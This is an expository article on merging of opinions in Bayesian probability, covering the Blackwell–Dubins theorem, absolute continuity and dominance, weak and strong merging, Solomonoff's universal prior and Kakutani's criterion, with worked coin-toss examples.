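# Merging of opinions, absolute continuity and the limits of Solomonoff convergence

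## The setting: forecasting an unknown random process

Merging of opinions is a topic in probability theory that concerns whether people who start from different probabilities and watch the same data end up making the same forecasts. In its basic form, a forecaster sees an endless stream of observations, which we take to be zeros and ones, and states the probability of each outcome before every observation. A random process μ, called the true process, generates the observations. The forecaster does not know μ but has a prior ξ, which is a probability measure over all infinite sequences of zeros and ones. The forecaster makes each forecast by conditioning ξ on the data so far, which is Bayesian updating. The question is whether these forecasts become as good as those of someone who knew μ from the start.

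Even someone who knows that a coin is fair guesses wrong half the time, so a forecaster should be compared with someone who knows the random process, not with a perfect predictor. Merging requires the forecaster's probabilities to approach those of the person who knows the process, and an equal number of right guesses does not guarantee this. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a coin that lands on one with probability 1/3 and a forecaster who is convinced that the probability is 1/4. The forecaster guesses zero every time, as would anyone who knew the coin, so the two make exactly the same mistakes forever, though their probabilities never get any closer.

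The same mathematics covers two people who disagree when neither knows the truth. In that version, μ is the second person's prior. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, part of an online lecture series on economic modelling, starts from this version. In both versions the guarantees hold "with probability one", which here always means probability one under μ.

### Two views of a probability measure

A measure on infinite sequences assigns probabilities to sets of sequences, called events. Listing the probability of each sequence would not define the measure, because under a fair coin, for example, every infinite sequence has probability zero. An event can concern only a finite history, such as "the sequence begins with 11", or the whole future, such as "every observation is a one" or "the share of ones tends to 0.6".

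Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, define a measure by the probabilities it assigns to finite histories. The empty history must have probability 1, and the probabilities of the two continuations x0 and x1 must add up to the probability of the history x. These probabilities determine the probability of every other event, by a standard extension theorem.

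One can also describe a measure as a table with a row for every finite history. The entry in each row is the probability that the next observation is a one, given that history. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, points out that each such table determines exactly one measure. A measure also determines every entry in its table, except in the rows for histories to which it gives probability zero.

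Bayes' rule is the passage between the two views. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the data come from one of two coins, with biases 0.5 and 0.6 (the bias being the probability of a one), and gives each coin a weight of one half. The probability of the history 11 is then ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.305. The same sum gives 0.245 for 10, 0.245 for 01 and 0.205 for 00. Adding these in pairs, the first observation is a one with probability 0.55 and a zero with probability 0.45. To get the table, divide:

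| History so far | Its probability under ξ | Forecast that the next observation is a one |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.305 / 0.55 ≈ 0.555 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 0.544 |

Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a path recovers the probability of the whole string, so 11 has probability 0.55 × 0.5545… = 0.305. The forecaster could also have computed the middle row by reweighting the coins. After a history x, a hypothesis's weight is its initial weight times the probability it gave to x, divided by ξ(x). Observing a single 1 raises the weight of the 0.6 coin from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55 ≈ 0.545, and averaging the two coins' probabilities of a 1 with the new weights again gives 0.555.

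Every table of next-step probabilities belongs to some measure, so any way of assigning these probabilities, however unreasonable, follows from some prior by Bayes' rule. Updating correctly therefore guarantees nothing about accuracy. Any guarantee has to come from a relation between ξ and μ.

### How the prior can relate to the true process

The mildest requirement one might place on the prior ξ is that it not exclude what can really happen. If ξ gives an event probability zero, conditioning leaves it at zero whatever the data, so a forecaster who starts out certain that not all ravens are black will never learn otherwise. Absolute continuity formalizes this requirement. The true process μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, written μ ≪ ξ, if every event A with ξ(A) = 0 also has μ(A) = 0.

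Absolute continuity is a strong condition because "every event" includes events about the infinite future. A coin of bias 0.5 and a coin of bias 0.6 both give positive probability to every finite history, so no finite amount of data strictly refutes either. But the long-run share of ones is 0.5 with probability 1 for the first coin and 0.6 with probability 1 for the second. Two measures are called singular when, as here, some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. Absolute continuity can also fail without the measures being singular. Suppose the true process picks a coin of bias 0.6 or 0.7 with equal chances and tosses it forever, while the forecaster has the prior from the table, with biases 0.5 and 0.6. Absolute continuity fails because the prior gives probability 0 to a long-run share of 0.7, but the measures are not singular because both give positive probability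 to a share of 0.6.

Dominance is a stronger relation, and usually an easier one to check. The prior ξ dominates μ if there is a constant c above zero such that

ξ(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every finite history x.

The two-coin prior dominates each of its coins with c = ½, because it gives each coin weight ½. In general, a prior has a grain of truth when it is a mixture that gives the true process some positive weight w, and it then dominates the true process with c = w. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats dominance and a grain of truth as the same thing, which is justified for probability measures. If ξ dominates μ with some c below 1, subtracting c · μ from ξ and rescaling the remainder gives another probability measure, so ξ is a mixture that gives μ weight c. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true process is one of the hypotheses. If a forecaster has a countable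 list of hypotheses, all with positive weight, its prior has a grain of truth whenever the problem is realizable.

Dominance implies absolute continuity because the inequality ξ(x) ≥ c · μ(x), which holds for every finite history x, extends to all events. Any event A can be covered by a list of finite histories whose total probability under ξ is arbitrarily close to ξ(A). Adding up the inequality over such lists gives ξ(A) ≥ c · μ(A), so μ(A) is zero whenever ξ(A) is.

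The converse fails, as Leike shows with a process μ that produces ones with probability 2/3 until the first zero appears and then behaves like a fair coin. Let the prior ξ be a fair coin throughout. On a run of t ones, the ratio of ξ to μ is (3/4)ᵗ, which falls below any positive constant as t grows, so ξ does not dominate μ. But the run ends with probability one, and after that the two measures make the same predictions and the ratio stays fixed, so μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. Unlike absolute continuity, dominance has to hold even along a sequence that almost surely never happens.

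### Measuring how far apart two measures are

The literature uses three distances to measure how close forecasts become. We can compare them on a single toss of a fair coin that the forecaster believes lands heads with probability 0.6.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two measures give to the same event:

T(μ, ξ) = sup |μ(A) − ξ(A)|, over all events A.

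For a single toss, the total variation distance between the two coins is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This distance always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the measures are singular, as QuantEcon notes. Over an infinite run of tosses, the two coins' measures are singular, so the distance is 1.

Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities. One first computes the affinity, the sum over outcomes of √(μ(x) · ξ(x)), which equals 1 when the measures agree. Here it is √0.30 + √0.20 ≈ 0.99494. In the convention of Huttegger and colleagues, the squared distance is twice the shortfall from 1:

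H² = 2(1 − affinity) ≈ 0.0101, so H ≈ 0.101.

Some texts leave out the factor 2. The Hellinger distance is useful because affinities multiply over independent observations, so we can calculate how small discrepancies accumulate along a sequence. The sum of the squared distances determines whether absolute continuity holds.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from scoring forecasts. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with ξ when μ generates the data:

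KL(μ, ξ) = Σ μ(x) · ln(μ(x) / ξ(x)), summed over outcomes x.

Someone who knows that the coin is fair has an expected loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.6931 per toss. The forecaster who believes the bias is 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.7136, a difference of 0.0204. If the true bias is 0.6 and the forecaster believes it is 0.5, the difference is 0.0201. The divergence is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance.

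If the KL divergence is small, the total variation distance T and the Hellinger distance H must also be small, because T² ≤ ½ KL (Pinsker's inequality) and H² ≤ KL. In the example, the two sides of Pinsker's inequality are nearly equal, at 0.0100 and 0.0102. But the KL divergence can be large even when the other two are small. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.001 and the forecaster gives it zero, the total variation distance is only 0.001 but the KL divergence is infinite.

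### Strong, weak and almost weak merging

We compare the two conditional measures μ(· | hₜ) and ξ(· | hₜ) as t grows, where hₜ denotes the first t observations. The kinds of merging differ in which events and times the comparison must cover.

In strong merging the probabilities become close for all events at once, including events about the infinite future. In symbols, with μ-probability 1,

sup |μ(A | hₜ) − ξ(A | hₜ)| → 0 as t → ∞, over all events A.

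Weak merging requires this only over a limited horizon. For every fixed number k, the same supremum must go to zero when A ranges over events determined by the next k observations. Noguchi cites a result of Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky that it is enough to check k = 1. If forecasts of the next observation are eventually right, so are forecasts of the next ten or the next thousand, though these may take longer.

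Almost weak merging also tolerates occasional lapses. In Noguchi's definition, for every tolerance ε > 0, every horizon k and μ-almost every sequence, there is a set D of times such that

|D ∩ {0, …, T − 1}| / T → 1 as T → ∞,

and at every time in D the two measures differ by at most ε on all events that the next k observations settle. The times outside D may go on forever, but their share of all times goes to zero.

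Strong merging implies weak merging, because strong merging covers all events, including those about the next k observations. Weak merging implies almost weak merging, because a gap that goes to zero eventually stays below ε. The converse of each implication is false.

Laplace's rule illustrates the difference between strong and weak merging. It follows from a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and after n ones in a row it gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to another one. If the true process produces only ones, then after 98 of them the forecaster gives probability 0.99 to a one on the next observation and 99/199 to ones on all of the next hundred. Both probabilities tend to 1 as the data accumulate. But the probability of ones forever is zero at the start and stays zero after any number of observations. The forecaster therefore merges weakly with the true process but gets no closer to it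 in the strong sense. In the raven example, such a forecaster grows ever more confident that the next raven will be black but remains certain that a non-black one will eventually turn up.

The same is true of processes other than pure ones. QuantEcon gives the example of a coin with a fixed bias of 0.65 and forecasters whose priors spread belief smoothly over all biases. Each prior gives probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65, so the coin is singular with respect to it. The forecasters' next-step forecasts still converge to 0.65.

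The process of pure ones also shows the gap between weak and almost weak merging. Suppose a forecaster is certain of a one at every step except the powers of two (steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), where it gives a one probability one half. The forecast is badly off infinitely often, so weak merging fails. But only 20 of the first million steps are powers of two, and their share tends to zero, so almost weak merging holds. Leike gives a more general construction of this kind. Such a forecaster may be good enough for someone who cares about average performance, but not for someone whose largest bets fall on the powers of two.

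### Where the theory comes from

The theory has two origins that for a long time had little connection. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then ξ merges strongly with μ. They did not address where a suitable prior might come from.

Ray Solomonoff worked on this forecasting problem. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe his aim as a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would overcome the shortcomings of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's. After a technical report in 1960, Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed priors that favour sequences with short programs on a universal computer. The paper has few rigorous results, according to its abstract. The main rigorous result came in 1978, after Leonid Levin had shown that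 a cleaned-up version of the prior, the universal semimeasure, dominates every computable measure with some constant C. As Solomonoff recounts in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the expected sum of the squared forecasting errors over the infinite sequence is then at most −½ ln C. Gács and Vitányi note that the proof uses only the prior's dominance, so it works for any countable family of processes.

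Game theorists came to the subject through the work of Blackwell and Dubins. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who meet repeatedly in the same game, each with a prior about how the others will play. They proved that if every player's prior merges with the play that their actual strategies produce, play converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Strong merging was more than they needed, because players who discount future payoffs don't need accurate beliefs about the infinite future. *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992; journal publication 1994) therefore introduced weak merging. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) added almost weak merging, along with many cases in which it holds and absolute continuity does not. Leike's 2016 thesis brought the economists' and computer scientists'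 results together, by its own account for the first time.

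## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and why it holds

Blackwell and Dubins gave a condition under which a forecaster's probabilities become right for the whole future, including events that no finite amount of data can settle. Let dₜ be the total variation distance between the conditional measures μ(· | hₜ) and ξ(· | hₜ) after t observations. The theorem is:

*If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then dₜ → 0 as t → ∞, with probability one under μ.*

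The theorem needs absolute continuity in one direction only, so the prior may allow events that the true process rules out. For example, the earlier prior gives weight ½ each to coins of bias 0.5 and 0.6. If the true coin has bias 0.5, a long-run share of 0.6 has probability ½ under ξ and 0 under μ, so ξ is not absolutely continuous with respect to μ. But μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, and the forecaster learns which coin it is. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, dₜ goes to zero with probability one under both measures.

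When μ is a second person's prior and not the truth, the theorem implies only that this person is certain the two will come to agree, and this person could be wrong. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, warn against reading "almost surely" as "surely", because the theorem does not guarantee agreement if the actual sequence belongs to a set to which μ gives probability zero.

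The theorem also requires a regularity condition. With zeros and ones, we get μ(A | hₜ) by dividing the probability of "hₜ and A" by the probability of hₜ. With real-valued observations, such as temperatures, each exact history usually has probability zero, so we cannot divide. Blackwell and Dubins therefore assumed that the prior is "predictive", meaning that for every t some rule assigns a probability measure over the future to each history, varies measurably with the history, and gives back the original measure when we average over histories. Such rules always exist if the observations take values in a standard Borel space, as QuantEcon notes, and this covers real numbers and vectors. Both measures must also be countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of a countable list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens.

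### The proof from the likelihood ratio

The standard proof follows one number, the likelihood ratio

Zₜ = μ(hₜ) / ξ(hₜ).

Under ξ, this ratio is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given the data so far, is its present value. To see this, weight each possible next ratio by the forecaster's probability for that observation:

Σ ξ(x | hₜ) · μ(hₜx) / ξ(hₜx) = Σ μ(hₜx) / ξ(hₜ) = μ(hₜ) / ξ(hₜ) = Zₜ, summed over x.

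In the two-coin example with a true bias of 0.5, the ratio starts at 1. It moves to 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.909 after a one and to 0.5/0.45 ≈ 1.111 after a zero. The forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, so the ratio's average under the forecaster's probabilities is still 1.

A theorem of Joseph Doob guarantees that a martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability one. So Zₜ has a finite limit Z with probability one under ξ, and absolute continuity carries this over to μ. Absolute continuity also makes the limit informative. It ensures that Z is the density of μ with respect to ξ, so that

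μ(A) = E[Z · 1_A] for every event A,

where E is the expectation under ξ and 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. In the example, Z is 2 on sequences whose share of ones tends to 0.5 and 0 on those whose share tends to 0.6. Had the forecaster been certain of the 0.6 coin, Zₜ would still converge under ξ, but to 0, and we could not recover μ from the limit.

The limit is positive with probability one under μ. We apply the density formula to the event that Z = 0:

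μ(Z = 0) = E[Z · 1_{Z = 0}] = 0,

because the quantity inside the expectation is zero everywhere.

Next we express dₜ through the ratio. Conditioning the density formula on the history gives μ(A | hₜ) = E[Z · 1_A | hₜ] / Zₜ, and therefore

μ(A | hₜ) − ξ(A | hₜ) = E[(Z/Zₜ − 1) · 1_A | hₜ].

This difference is largest when A is the event that Z exceeds Zₜ. Since Z/Zₜ − 1 has conditional mean zero, its positive part accounts for exactly half of its mean absolute value. So

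dₜ = (conditional expectation of |Z − Zₜ| given hₜ) / (2Zₜ).

We can check the formula on the two coins. If the forecaster's current weight on the true coin is w, then Zₜ = 2w, and Z is 2 with probability w and 0 otherwise. The numerator is w(2 − 2w) + (1 − w)2w = 4w(1 − w) and the denominator is 4w, so the distance over the whole future is dₜ = 1 − w, the weight the forecaster still puts on the wrong coin.

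The denominator tends to 2Z, which is positive under μ, so we only need to show that the numerator goes to zero. This does not follow immediately from Zₜ → Z, because the expectation covers every continuation of the history, not just the one that occurs. Suppose first that Z is bounded, and let Wₘ be the largest gap |Z − Zₖ| over all times k from m onwards. For t ≥ m, the numerator is at most the conditional expectation of Wₘ given hₜ. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, this expectation tends to Wₘ as the data accumulate. Since Wₘ goes to zero as m grows, the numerator goes to zero as t grows. If Z is unbounded, we cut it off at a high level M. In the limit, the part above M adds at most twice the excess of Z over M. This excess is zero once M is larger than the value of Z on the actual sequence, so the numerator still goes to zero.

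The theorem allows shared evidence to drive opinions apart for a while. The distance dₜ can rise from one step to the next, even on average. In a small example from QuantEcon, the forecaster gives each of five possible worlds probability 1/5, while the true probabilities are 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The distance starts at 0.2. The first observation reveals whether the world is one of the first two or one of the last three, and it raises the expected distance under μ to 0.233. The second reveals the world and brings the distance to zero.

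### The proof by bets

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, call the martingale proof elegant but unintuitive, and offer one that needs only a law of large numbers. They show that two people who never stop disagreeing can make a series of bets that each person is sure of winning on average. Since they cannot both win, they must disagree about what is possible.

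Their example is a coin that one person believes to be fair, while another believes that it lands on one with probability ½ + ε. Let the second person pay the first x dollars after a one and y dollars after a zero, with a negative sum meaning a payment the other way. We want both to expect to win one dollar on every toss:

½x + ½y = 1

(½ + ε)x + (½ − ε)y = −1

The solution is x = 1 − 1/ε and y = 1 + 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, the first person receives 11 dollars after a zero and pays 9 dollars after a one. The first person thinks the coin is fair, so they expect to gain ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = 1 dollar. The second person takes the other side and thinks the bias is 0.6, so they expect to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 dollar. If they bet on every toss, then by the law of large numbers each is certain that their own average gain will tend to one dollar per toss. The event that the second person's average gain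 tends to one dollar therefore has probability 1 under that person's measure and 0 under the first person's, so absolute continuity fails.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, with positive probability under μ, the distance dₜ does not go to zero. Then for some fixed ε there is a set D of sequences, with μ(D) > 0, along which the two measures infinitely often differ by more than ε on some event. Miller and Sanchirico show that we can always choose a disputed event C whose outcome becomes known after finitely many further observations, because events of this kind approximate all others. Let p be the probability of C under ξ and q its probability under μ, given the history. The person with prior μ pays the person with prior ξ

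(2 − p − q) / (p − q) if C happens, and −(p + q) / (p − q) if it does not.

Each then expects to gain exactly one dollar, and since p and q differ by more than ε, no payment exceeds 2/ε.

They make each new bet only after they know the outcome of the last one. The expected gain from each bet is then the same whatever happened in the earlier ones, so the gains are uncorrelated, though not independent. Because the stakes are limited, a law of large numbers still applies. Let E be the event that the sequence lies in D and the average gain of the person with prior ξ tends to −1. Under μ, E has the same positive probability as D, but under ξ it has probability zero, because there the average gain is certain to tend to +1 whenever the bets go on forever. So μ is not absolutely continuous with respect to ξ.

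The argument also covers real-valued observations, where it gives a slightly stronger result than the original theorem. A measure can have more than one rule for its conditional probabilities, and Blackwell and Dubins proved only that for each choice of rule for ξ, some choice for μ merges with it. Miller and Sanchirico prove that every choice for μ does, provided that a countable collection of events generates all the events about each observation.

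The mathematician Vladimir Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, turns the betting idea into a result that does not assume absolute continuity. A third person, Sceptic, bets play money separately against two forecasters at the odds they announce. When their forecasts are far apart, Sceptic bets so that the money held against each forecaster is multiplied by √(q/p) divided by the affinity of the two forecasts, where p is the probability that forecaster gave to what happens and q is the probability the other gave. If the forecasters give a one probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a one multiplies the two sums by 1.101 and 0.918, and a zero multiplies them by 0.899 and 1.124. The product of the two sums rises by the same 1% either way. If the forecasts never converge, the product grows without limit, so Sceptic wins unlimited sums from at least one forecaster and discredits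 that forecaster. This holds on every sequence, even if the forecasters do not update by Bayes' rule.

### What the bets reveal about the assumption

Miller and Sanchirico think their proof makes the theorem less compelling. When there are finitely many possibilities, absolute continuity amounts to open-mindedness, since a uniform prior rules nothing out. But the uniform measure on infinite sequences of zeros and ones is the fair-coin measure, which assigns probability one to the share of ones tending to one half. They call this measure highly "opinionated". Absolute continuity requires that every statistic of the data that converges to a value with probability one under ξ does so under μ too. The proof constructs a statistic, the average winnings, out of any lasting disagreement. Since Miller and Sanchirico see no independent way to interpret the condition in terms of behaviour, they conclude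 that it is the "economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence".

Miller and Sanchirico also argue that if we filled in two tables of next-step probabilities at random, we would have no reason to expect the entries far down to resemble each other, so any eventual agreement must already be in the priors. They would prefer to replace general conditions like absolute continuity with specific restrictions on beliefs, drawn from what we know about human behaviour.

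Absolute continuity is sufficient for strong merging and essentially necessary. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) prove in Proposition 1 of *Merging and Testing Opinions* that if ξ gives every finite history positive probability and merges strongly with μ, then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. They need only assume that large distances between the forecasts of ξ and μ become improbable, which is weaker than convergence with probability one.

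For countably additive measures, a short argument shows that merging requires absolute continuity. Suppose absolute continuity fails, so some event A has ξ(A) = 0 and μ(A) > 0. The forecaster's probability for A stays at zero whatever the data. But if A is true, μ(A | hₜ) tends to 1 with probability one under μ, again by Lévy's theorem. So the distance dₜ tends to 1 with probability at least μ(A).

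The word "essentially" is needed because some priors rule out a finite history. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the first observation will be a zero and treats the rest as fair tosses, while the true process is a fair coin throughout. If the first observation is a one, Bayes' rule does not determine the forecaster's new beliefs. The forecaster may continue to treat the coin as fair, and will then assign the correct probabilities to all future observations even though absolute continuity fails.

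Without absolute continuity, the forecasts can still merge on some sequences. Nielsen and Stewart assume only that ξ gives positive probability to every finite history that has positive probability under μ. They prove that, with probability one under μ, the two measures either reach consensus, with the distance going to 0, or polarize, with the distance going to 1. Both outcomes occur in the earlier example, where the true process picks a coin of bias 0.6 or 0.7 and the forecaster considers only 0.5 and 0.6. The distance goes to 0 if the coin has bias 0.6, but it goes to 1 if the coin has bias 0.7, because the forecaster becomes convinced that the bias is 0.6.

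This result also partly answers Vovk's complaint about the original theorem. He imagines two forecasters who agree on everything except two events. Each gives one of these events a probability of one in a million and the other a probability of zero, but they disagree about which is which. Absolute continuity fails in both directions, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. But if the forecasters agree on which finite histories are possible, then by Nielsen and Stewart's result each can expect consensus with probability 0.999999.

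The theorem still has content despite the equivalence. Absolute continuity is a property of the two measures, and we can sometimes verify it before seeing any data, for instance when the prior gives the true process positive weight. Miller and Sanchirico themselves accept that the condition is reasonable in one classic case that Blackwell and Dubins had pointed out, where people agree that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution and disagree only about a finite number of parameters.

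### Two agents with opposite priors about a coin

QuantEcon works through a case of this kind. Two agents agree that a coin has a fixed probability p of landing on one, but the first believes p is low and the second believes it is high. Their priors over p are Beta(1,8), with density 8(1 − p)⁷, and Beta(8,1), with density 8p⁷. For the first toss, the first agent assigns probability 1/9 to a one and the second assigns 8/9. Both densities are positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the agents assign probability zero to the same sets of biases. Absolute continuity therefore holds in both directions, and each agent is certain that they will eventually agree.

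After n tosses with k ones, the forecasts for the next toss are (k + 1)/(n + 9) and (k + 8)/(n + 9). They differ by 7/(n + 9) whatever the tosses were. After 600 tosses the difference is 7/609, or about 0.011.

The distance over the whole future shrinks much more slowly. It equals the total variation distance between the agents' current distributions over p, because the long-run share of ones will reveal p, and given p the agents agree about everything else. At the start, the agents disagree most about whether the long-run share will be below one half. The first gives this probability 255/256 and the second 1/256, so the distance is 0.99. QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin with a fixed bias of 0.65, a case the theorem does not cover. The coin landed on one 386 times, and the distance fell to 0.23. The agents then disagreed most about whether the long-run share would be below about 0.641.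 The first gave this a probability of about 0.62 and the second about 0.38.

| | Before any tosses | After 600 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between next-toss forecasts | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 | 7/609 ≈ 0.011 |
| Distance over the whole future | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The two rows behave differently because the whole-future distance depends on the gap between the agents' distributions over p relative to their width. The gap between the means shrinks like 1/n, but the distributions narrow like 1/√n, so the distance shrinks only like 1/√n. For a coin of bias 0.65, QuantEcon's approximation for the distance is 5.85/√n. At that rate, the distance takes about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01, while the next-toss forecasts are that close after 691.

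If we take the first agent's measure as μ and the second's as ξ, the likelihood ratio from the first proof tends to ((1 − p)/p)⁷, where p is the long-run share of ones. This limit is positive and finite for any p strictly between 0 and 1. In the simulated run, the ratio was 0.017 after 600 tosses, and its limit for p = 0.65 is 0.013.

### The theorem gives no rate

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees that dₜ goes to zero but gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon also simulated 80 sequences for which the theorem does apply, by drawing each coin's bias from the first agent's prior. The average distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. Convergence was slowest for coins with a bias below 0.004, because the second agent's prior density there is about 10⁻¹⁶ or less, which takes a lot of data to overcome.

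Merging can be slow even when the prior gives the truth a large weight. Suppose the true process is a fair coin, and the forecaster gives weight ½ to it and ½ to a process that behaves like a fair coin until step N and then produces only zeros. Before step N, both hypotheses give every history the same probability, so the weights stay at ½. The forecaster therefore gives probability ½ to the event that every toss from step N on is zero. This event has probability zero under the true process, so dₜ stays at exactly ½, even though the forecast for each toss before step N is correct. Soon after step N a one appears and the distance drops to zero. N can be as large as we like, and the prior still dominates the true process with the same constant ½.

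Vovk writes that results about the infinite future, including his own, are "merely asymptotic", and that it is not obvious how to make them quantitative. Explicit bounds do exist for forecasts of the next observation.

The same example shows why the theorem needs countable additivity. Suppose the forecaster does not know N and spreads belief over all whole numbers so evenly that each value has probability zero. No countably additive measure can do this, because the probabilities would add to zero instead of one. But Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, a standard foundation of Bayesian theory, allow measures that are additive only over finitely many events. For such a forecaster, the change to endless zeros always lies in the future, so no data ever count against it. Pomatto and colleagues give a counterexample of this form where the prior gives the true process weight ½ and the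 distance stays at ½ or more forever.

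## How to test for absolute continuity, and how demanding it is

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is useful only if we can tell when absolute continuity holds. The forecaster does not know the true process μ, so cannot check the condition directly. But we can work out whether the prior would merge with any given candidate for μ.

### Looking for a grain of truth

The easiest check is whether the prior gives the process positive weight. If the forecaster has a countable list of hypotheses, we only need to find the process on the list.

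Absolute continuity can also hold when the true process is not on the list of hypotheses. If the prior gives positive weight w to a hypothesis ν, then ξ(A) ≥ w · ν(A) for every event A, so any process that is absolutely continuous with respect to ν is also absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. For example, Leike's process favours ones until the first zero and then behaves like a fair coin. It is absolutely continuous with respect to the fair coin, so it need not be on the list if the fair coin is.

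Coins with different fixed biases produce mutually singular distributions over infinite sequences of tosses, so, as QuantEcon notes, a mixture of such coins passes the test for bias p only if it gives positive weight to exactly p, however much weight it gives to nearby biases. A uniform prior over biases therefore fails for every coin. If we move half of its weight onto the rational biases, giving each a positive share, it passes for those biases and still fails for all the others.

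### Independent observations

Suppose that the observations are independent under both measures, though their probabilities may change from step to step. Let ρₙ be the affinity between the two forecasts for step n, and assume that both forecasts allow the same outcomes. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that the measures are then absolutely continuous with respect to each other if the sum of 1 − ρₙ over all steps is finite, and singular if it is infinite. Since the squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts is H² = 2(1 − ρₙ), summing the squared distances gives the same test.

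The proof uses the square root of Z, the likelihood ratio after N steps. Because the observations are independent, the expected value of this square root under ξ is the product ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_N, which tends to zero exactly when the sum of the shortfalls is infinite. In that case, Z tends to zero with probability one under ξ. Under μ, 1/Z is a martingale and has a finite limit with probability one, so Z tends to zero with probability zero. The two measures are therefore mutually singular.

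If the product stays above zero, the expected squared difference between √Z at step N and at a later step M is 2(1 − ρ_{N+1}…ρ_M), which goes to zero as N grows. The ratio then converges in mean, so its limit still has expected value 1 and is the density of μ with respect to ξ. The same argument works with the two measures exchanged.

### Two drifting coins

Suppose the prior is a fair coin, and the true process is one of two coins whose bias starts at 0.9 and drifts towards 0.5. On toss n, the fast-drifting coin has bias 0.5 + 0.4/n and the slow-drifting coin has bias 0.5 + 0.4/√n. When a bias differs from 0.5 by a small amount e, its squared Hellinger distance from the fair coin is about e². The squared distances for the fast coin are therefore about 0.16/n², and their sum is finite. For the slow coin they are about 0.16/n, and their sum grows without limit, like 0.16 ln n.

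| Toss | Bias of fast coin | Sum of H² so far | Bias of slow coin | Sum of H² so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.211 | 0.9 | 0.211 |
| 100 | 0.504 | 0.316 | 0.54 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 0.50004 | 0.317 | 0.504 | 1.640 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5000004 | 0.317 | 0.5004 | 2.377 |

So the fast coin is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, and the slow coin is singular. The distance over the whole future is about 0.03 after 100 tosses of the fast coin, but exactly 1 after any number of tosses of the slow coin. QuantEcon finds the same difference for normally distributed observations whose mean shrinks to zero like c/n (absolutely continuous) or c/√n (singular).

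The long-run share of ones is 0.5 for both the slow coin and a fair coin, so it does not distinguish them. Suppose instead that we keep a score, adding 1/√n if toss n is a one and subtracting 1/√n if it is a zero. The score after N tosses, divided by ln N, tends to 0 for a fair coin and to 0.8 for the slow coin. The event that this ratio tends to 0 therefore has probability 1 under the fair coin's measure and probability 0 under the slow coin's. The evidence builds up very slowly, and after a million tosses the slow coin's expected score is only about three standard deviations above that of a fair coin.

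### Observations that depend on the past

In most processes, the probabilities depend on what has happened before. Yuri Kabanov, Robert Liptser and Albert Shiryaev published a theorem for these processes in 1977, and Huttegger and colleagues derive its form for binary sequences. If both measures give every finite history positive probability, then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ exactly when, with μ-probability one, the squared Hellinger distances between their next-step forecasts have a finite sum along the sequence.

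The sum now depends on the sequence, and it may have no upper bound that holds for all sequences. In Leike's example, each step up to and including the first zero adds about 0.029, and later steps add nothing. The sum is infinite on the sequence of all ones, but μ gives that sequence probability zero.

The theorem also explains why Laplace's rule fails to merge strongly with a coin of fixed bias p, even though its forecasts converge to p. After n tosses the typical error is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which adds about 1/(4n) to the sum, so the total grows like ¼ ln n. When the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, errors that shrink like 1/√n are just too slow, but any higher power of 1/n is fast enough.

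An expected value is sometimes easier to compute. Huttegger and colleagues use the condition that the expected value of ln(μ(hₜ)/ξ(hₜ)) under μ stays below some finite bound as t grows. This expected value is the KL divergence over the first t observations. Since H² is at most the KL divergence at each step, a finite bound makes the expected sum of the squared distances finite, and absolute continuity follows. The fast coin meets the condition, with a total of about 0.58. The condition is sufficient for absolute continuity but not necessary.

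### Why open-mindedness about finite histories is not enough

A prior can give every finite history positive probability and still fail to merge with the truth. The fair-coin prior is an example, since it is singular with respect to the slow coin. Positive probability guarantees only that the likelihood ratio μ(hₜ)/ξ(hₜ) is finite at each time. Absolute continuity also requires that, with μ-probability one, the ratio does not grow to infinity. On data from the slow coin, the ratio grows to infinity roughly like t^0.32.

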